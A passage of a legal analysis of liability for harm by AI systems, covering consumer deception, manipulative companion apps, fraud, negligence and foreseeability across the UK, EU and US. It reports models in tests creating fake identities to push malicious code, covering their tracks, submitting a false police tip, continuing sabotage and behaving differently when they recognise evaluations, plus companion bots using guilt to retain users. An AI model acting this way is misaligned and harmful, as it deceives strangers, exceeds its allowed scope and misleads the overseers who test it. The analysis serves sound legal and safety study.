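The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, partly fills this gap by calling for an initial report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But a company can't report a breach it hasn't noticed, and according to California, OpenAI learned of the attack only when the victim contacted the company.

The Act may not cover models still in testing, because it generally exempts research and development before a product reaches the market. Greenblatt attributes only about 5 per cent of the agents' activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest to an internal model that OpenAI had not released. On a narrow reading, the Act's duties would apply mainly to GPT-5.6 Sol. The Commission's guidance supports a broader reading, because it expects developers to manage systemic risks from the start of a model's main training run. The Commission's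 power to fine these developers began on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack, so a case may not settle the question for some time.

### Which agent harms are covered

| Harm | Position at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| A paid agent overspends its user's money | Mostly covered by contract and consumer law in the UK and EU; in the US it depends heavily on the company's terms |
| An agent injures somebody | Covered if a person or company was careless; no need to prove carelessness if the agent is part of a defective product, or from 9 December in EU countries that have adopted the new rules |
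| An agent breaks into a computer | Civil claims are uncertain; probably no hacking offence unless a person intended the access |
| A developer's tests endanger the public | Uncertain; California's lawsuit is the main test |
| An agent costs a stranger money without injury or damage | Mostly outside the law in England, Germany and most US states; covered in France if there was fault |
| An agent nearly causes a disaster | Mostly outside any duty to report |

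Existing law is harder to apply when several agents cause harm together. Suppose that five petrol stations in a town each use an agent to set prices, and the agents learn that nobody gains from undercutting the others, so drivers pay 8p a litre more. In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed in simulations that simple pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without communicating. Competition law in all three jurisdictions generally requires some agreement or coordination between the companies, and here each owner only told an agent to maximise profit. If the owners had agreed to charge the same prices, they would have broken the law, and in Britain they could have gone to prison.

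## Harm caused by AI systems that deceive

A company whose AI system misleads people may not have intended to deceive anyone. That is usually no defence under consumer law, but fraud cannot be committed by accident. Legal protection also depends on whom the system misled. A customer who believed a chatbot's false promise can rely on several laws. Few laws protect a stranger who received fake messages from an AI agent, and almost none protect developers whose own model behaves differently when tested.

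### Companies that mislead their customers

The FTC has used the same test of deception since 1983. It must show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably, and that it was material, meaning likely to affect what people bought or did. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone was misled, so a seller who sincerely believes a useless product works can still break the law.

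Most of the FTC's AI cases concern ordinary exaggeration by sellers. It announced five in September 2024, three of which involved dubious business opportunities, according to Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*. The sellers in those three had promised that AI would help customers make money from online shops. The FTC alleged that another company, DoNotPay, had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one. DoNotPay paid $193,000 to settle. Such cases continued after President Trump returned to office. In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado of advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, when independent tests had put it at 53 per cent on general writing.

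The FTC can find a claim deceptive more easily than it can punish the company that made it. It usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, and in 2021 the Supreme Court took away its main way of getting refunds for customers. It can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation from a company that breaks an earlier order or knowingly breaks a specific rule, such as the 2024 rule against fake reviews.

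The September 2024 group also included Rytr, which sold a writing assistant that could produce customer reviews. The FTC alleged that subscribers could generate genuine-sounding reviews from very little input, and that some had generated tens of thousands, according to Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*. Rytr posted no reviews itself. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* explains that the FTC relied partly on a "means and instrumentalities" theory, under which a company can be liable for supplying a tool that others use to deceive. In December 2024, Rytr agreed to stop offering review generators, without admitting liability.

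The FTC set aside the Rytr order on 22 December 2025. It decided that the facts it had alleged did not amount to a violation and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes this as the first time the agency had acted on a White House instruction to review its past orders for such burdens. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation* (2025) reports the FTC's view that the law does not allow it to condemn a service simply because people might misuse it. The commission reached this decision under the same statute but with a different majority, and its chair was now Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the original case as a commissioner.

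There is a fair case for the reversal, because an honest customer could use the tool to tidy up a clumsy review. But the FTC had also alleged that the software added specific details its users never supplied, which fixing grammar doesn't require. After the reversal, federal action is less likely against developers whose customers do the deceiving. Companies that mislead people about their own AI still risk federal action. *FTC Sets Aside Rytr LLC Final Order*, by the American law firm Wiggin and Dana, notes that the FTC promised to keep pursuing them when it announced the reversal.

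### Whose words are they?

British and EU rules on unfair commercial practices don't require intent either. Suppose an energy company's chatbot tells a pensioner that she can leave a tariff at any time for free. She signs up, but has to pay a £150 exit fee when she leaves. Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, a company breaks the law if it gives false information that is likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, even if no employee wrote or saw it. The EU's 2005 directive, on which the British rule is based, works in much the same way.

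She could also sue for misrepresentation, a false statement that leads someone to sign a contract. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, the company has to pay unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement, which is difficult when nobody there had read it. But she would first have to persuade a judge that the chatbot's words were the company's. *When chatbots mislead* (Young, 2026) points out that the traditional rules depend on human intention and agency. According to Enyo Law, no English court has decided whether an AI system can make a statement on somebody's behalf.

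According to Slaughter and May, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks a court would probably treat the facilities on a company's own website as authorised by the company, and a chatbot's statements there as made on its behalf. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, although the airline's policy did not allow this. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and awarded the passenger about C$650.

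A general assistant is harder to fit into these rules. If the pensioner had asked ChatGPT about the tariff, the energy company would have made no statement to her. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thinks the developer of a general model is unlikely to be "making a statement" to its users. A provider that labels answers as AI-generated and says that nobody has reviewed them faces even less risk of liability, though it may be making implied promises about how it built and tested the system.

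Wong, writing in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, thinks that developers may owe more than this. If a company markets its chatbot as an intelligent assistant, he argues, a judge could hold its advice to the standard of a competent human secretary. He doubts that a general disclaimer could reduce the duty to nothing, since a person who charged for detailed medical advice could not avoid responsibility that way. He also doubts that the duty should cover everything a chatbot can produce, because people deliberately trick chatbots into absurd answers.

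In 1963 the House of Lords decided that people can be liable under English law for careless statements on which others reasonably rely. An advertising agency had lost £17,000 after a bank gave a careless reference for one of the agency's clients, but the bank won because it had given the reference "without responsibility". Since 1977 a business's disclaimer has also had to be reasonable. A one-line warning may well be reasonable for a free chatbot that suggests recipes, but much less so for an AI tax adviser that costs £40 a month.

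Few people will go to court to find out, because the sums are usually small. Wong doubts that anyone misled by ChatGPT would think it worthwhile to sue OpenAI without organised backing. The Canadian passenger could afford to argue over C$650 because he used a cheap online tribunal.

### Steering people without lying to them

A system can also mislead people about why it is talking to them, even if every sentence is harmless. In 2025 Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues examined 1,200 goodbyes that users had sent to popular companion apps. More than a third of the replies used emotional pressure, such as guilt or a hint that the user would miss something. In experiments, these replies kept people talking for much longer, up to 14 times as long by one measure.

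Suppose a widower in Turin pays €15 a month for a companion app. Whenever he says goodnight, it replies that the evenings are lonely without him. He stays up late and keeps the subscription a year longer than he meant to, which costs him €180.

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if three conditions are met. The system must have the aim or the effect of seriously impairing people's ability to make an informed decision. They must then take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm to somebody or be reasonably likely to. The widower's loss of €180 and his tiredness probably don't count as significant harm. If he lost his job or became seriously ill as a result, the ban might apply.

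The developers may have trained the system only to keep people talking, and found that guilt worked, without anyone at the company choosing it as a technique. The preamble to the EU AI Act says a company need not intend the harm, and Commission guidance from February 2025 says a system can pick up manipulative techniques in training. Defence lawyers will still argue about the word "purposefully" in the Act's ban on manipulative techniques. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, but it does not list loneliness, and it too applies only where the harm is significant.

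The Act's duty to tell people that they are dealing with a chatbot has no threshold of harm, but it doesn't help the widower, who knows that his companion is software. He is better off under the 2005 consumer directive. It bans undue influence, meaning pressure from a position of power that significantly limits a consumer's ability to decide, and the pressure only has to be likely to change what an average consumer does. The Commission reads this to include decisions to keep using a service. The Italian authorities could therefore act over his €180, though they would probably wait until many users had complained.

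| Law | What the authorities must show | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| FTC Act (US) | Likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them | Usually none for a first violation |
| Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act (UK) | Likely to change an average consumer's decision | 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if higher |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (EU) | Likely to change an average consumer's decision | At least 4 per cent of turnover in the countries affected, for large cross-border cases |
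| AI Act's ban on manipulation (EU) | A distorted decision and significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | €35 million, or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover if higher |
| AI Act's chatbot disclosure duty (EU) | Users not told, and the use of AI not obvious | €15 million, or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover if higher |

None of these rules requires proof of intent to deceive. Among the EU rules, the AI Act's ban carries the largest fine, but breaches of it are the hardest to prove, so European authorities may well prefer to use the consumer directive even where the ban arguably applies.

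The UK has no specific ban on manipulative AI and no general duty to tell users they are talking to a chatbot. Its consumer law has the same rule on undue influence as the EU's. It also bans traders from posing as consumers, whether or not this changes anyone's decision, so an app may not invent a fellow customer who praises the premium version. These rules apply only where there is a purchase or something like it, so they would mostly not cover a companion chatbot that only shifts its user's politics, as in AWO's scenario.

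In the United States, the FTC can act against an unfair practice if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had signed people up for Prime without proper consent and made it hard to cancel. The case didn't involve AI, but the same law would apply to a company that trained a chatbot to do this. That month the FTC also ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they monitor their companion chatbots.

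Since 2019, California has banned using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. The law requires intent to mislead, so a company that forgot to disclose its bot would not break it. The state's newer law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is stricter because its disclosure duty doesn't depend on the company's intent.

### Fake accounts and a false tip

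All of these laws protect consumers from businesses, but some of the people whom AI agents misled in 2026 had bought nothing. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well seven models could hack a simulated network. It gave them internet access and switched off their developers' filters against hacking. During the test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project.

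According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the model researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also sent people messages and files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it admitted that harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

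The activity lasted from 25 July until a security alert on 28 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and AISI found them in one run with an OpenAI model. Nobody had told the models to deceive anyone or told them not to. Pinsent Masons reports that AISI had not told them what they were prohibited from doing on the internet.

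Ten days before the alert, a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had misled or tried to mislead the police. Anthropic was testing it by having it invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

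Police learned of Claude's false tip only when Anthropic told them in October, and the police department called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". Police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and no investigator had ever received it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this and similar cases as having minimal impact.

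### Fraud needs somebody who knew

A person who did either of these things might have committed a crime. In England it is an offence to waste police time by knowingly making a false report that suggests one has information useful to an inquiry. Pennsylvania has a similar offence for pretending to have information when one knows one has none. The wording of both offences describes the tip almost exactly, except that no person at Anthropic knew about it.

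The Fraud Act 2006 has the same limit. To commit fraud by false representation, a person must act dishonestly, know that the statement is or might be untrue or misleading, and intend to gain money or property or cause somebody to lose it. The Act does cover false statements made to machines, so someone who types a stolen card number into a website can commit fraud even if no human reads it. It has no equivalent rule for a machine that makes the false statement.

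Since September 2025, a large organisation in the UK can also be guilty of failing to prevent fraud by an employee, agent or other associated person who meant to benefit it, even if the organisation did not know of or intend the fraud. But an associated person must have committed the fraud, so the offence would not cover a company whose software misled people without anyone intending it to.

Deceit, the civil equivalent, requires a claimant to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false, did not believe it, or did not care whether it was true. The House of Lords set this test in 1889, in a case about a Plymouth company that had told investors in the 1880s that it had the right to run its trams by steam. The company needed official consent, which the directors wrongly took for granted, and it collapsed after consent was refused. The Lords decided that the directors had not committed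 deceit, because they had honestly believed the statement.

The taskforce applied this to chatbots. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) quotes the taskforce's view that deceit is possible only if the developer or user intended the false output, or was reckless about its truth, and also intended somebody to believe it. A&O Shearman adds that nobody needs to have checked each message if people were sufficiently involved in setting the system's parameters or objectives. A shop has probably committed deceit if it tells its sales bot to warn every caller that stock is nearly gone when its warehouse is full, but probably not if it only tells the bot to sell as much as possible and the bot comes up with the same warning.

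If the second shop's manager reads customers' complaints and still leaves the bot running, a judge could find that he did not care whether its statements were true. AISI's staff are in a much better position because they stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Any earlier carelessness would not by itself show that they were indifferent to the truth.

### What negligence can still reach

Negligence doesn't depend on what anyone believed. For AI-generated statements, the taskforce suggests that judges should focus more on careless decisions about design, testing and deployment than on the false sentence. This particularly helps strangers such as the maintainer, who received messages from people who didn't exist. Asking on whose behalf they wrote wouldn't help, but a judge could easily ask whether AISI had set up its test with reasonable care.

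AISI has published much of the evidence. It admitted that it had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test while it ran. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable unless it went beyond its scope. AISI pointed out that its settings were common practice in such tests. English judges give some weight to common practice but can still find it careless.

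Suppose the maintainer had approved the code, and it had wiped the files of a dental practice that installed the software. According to Freshfields, the taskforce considers it "highly likely" that the developer or deployer of an AI system would be liable for harm that the system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The practice would still have to show that AISI owed a duty to users of software AISI had never heard of, and that its loss was more than lost income. In fact, nobody suffered such a loss, so nobody has a claim. The maintainer wasted some time and had reason to feel alarmed, but negligence law does not compensate for either.

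The Philadelphia police also couldn't claim much for one false tip in a spam folder. Detectives might have wasted months if other models had sent 10,000 convincing tips, but public bodies usually can't recover the cost of their ordinary work. Contract law offers a little more recourse. GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, confirmed that some of the agent's actions had broken its terms of service. That entitled GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind, which it did with AISI's help.

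### Models that mislead their testers

Developers decide whether to release a model partly by testing how it behaves, so a model that behaves differently in tests can mislead them about the rest of its behaviour. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

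The researchers warn that invalid justifications could make models harder to monitor. Someone who reads only the model's reasoning may conclude that it made an innocent mistake about where it was. The researchers' findings don't show that the model intended to deceive anyone, and AISI says it cannot be certain how far the model understood that its actions were real.

Other evidence from 2026 is mixed. In one set of AISI tests of whether models would continue sabotage of safety research, Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so 7 per cent of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 did so 3 per cent, and Opus 4.7 never did. AISI advised caution about these results, partly because models are increasingly aware that they are being evaluated. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed sabotage in four models, including 2025 versions of Claude. Transformer's *Claude Mythos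 knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

When an AI model recognises a test and behaves differently, the results first mislead its developers, who have no legal claim against the model. Other people are at risk later, perhaps after a hospital or bank has relied on those results. Until then, very little law applies. California's SB 53 requires a report only in narrow circumstances, and the UK's AI Security Institute cannot block a release. In the EU, a developer of one of the most capable models might breach its duty to assess systemic risks, even before anyone is hurt, if it keeps using tests that it knows the model can recognise.

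Consumer law might also apply early. Suppose a developer advertises that its assistant passed every safety test, but the assistant passed because it recognised them. The advertisement could be deceptive under the FTC's standard even though the developer believed it, because companies need a reasonable basis for their claims. The FTC or a state would have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which is plausible for an assistant that manages people's savings. California's claim that OpenAI misled the public about its testing rests on a similar idea.

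Other safety regimes depend on products behaving in tests as they do in use. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that recognised emissions tests and cut the car's pollution during them. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty. Prosecutors could identify people who had planned the deception. An AI model may learn during training to recognise tests and behave differently in them without any engineer intending it, in which case there would be no one to prosecute for planning the deception.

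### Whether a published warning makes harm foreseeable

Developers and AISI publish many of these results, so a person harmed by a deceptive model next year could argue that its developer had been warned. English judges have considered published warnings before, in a case about two men who lost the use of their legs after spinal injections at a Chesterfield hospital in 1947. The judges accepted that disinfectant had seeped into the glass ampoules of anaesthetic through invisible cracks. In 1954 the Court of Appeal decided that the staff had not been negligent, because nobody had known of the danger in 1947. But a textbook had described the danger in 1951, and Lord Justice Denning said that by 1954 it would be negligent not to realise it.

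Developers' safety reports could serve the same purpose as that textbook. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed that summer's incidents partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. It added that the company's earlier reports on its models had described both. A claimant would quote that sentence to show that acts of this kind were foreseeable. It could also weaken the product liability defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 1997 that this defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the manufacturer knew.

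Developers could reasonably reply that they can't predict who will be harmed, or how, from a test in which a model continues sabotage 7 per cent of the time in a situation that researchers invented. If a general tendency to mislead were enough to make harm foreseeable, almost any harm by any large model would be foreseeable, and judges are reluctant to impose duties owed to an unlimited number of people. Developers could also point to their safeguards. A&O Shearman thinks that the extensive precautions at most established developers may show that they took reasonable care, even if a court found that they owed a duty.

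The taskforce's comparison with knives helps them less. The taskforce reasoned that a knife manufacturer isn't usually liable for a stabbing, even though it knows that some customers are violent, because the criminal's own decision breaks the chain of causation. A&O Shearman doubts that the comparison works for models whose misuse could do far more widespread damage. The comparison fits even less well where the model itself produces the deception, because there is no criminal whose decision could break the chain.

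Foreseeability is therefore probably the easiest part of the claim to prove, at least against a developer whose own reports describe the behaviour. Duty and breach are harder. The claimant would have to identify a precaution that a careful developer would have taken, such as checking whether the model behaves differently when it seems to detect a test, or requiring human approval before it contacts strangers.

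Relying on published results also rewards companies that publish nothing. The taskforce met a similar problem when it suggested that a developer who sends out safety updates may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman thought the risk of being careless without the updates would outweigh the temptation to stop sending them. Much the same is true of tests. A court can order a company to hand over internal results that it never published. If the company kept no records, the taskforce thinks judges could draw inferences against it or treat the claimant's evidence more favourably.
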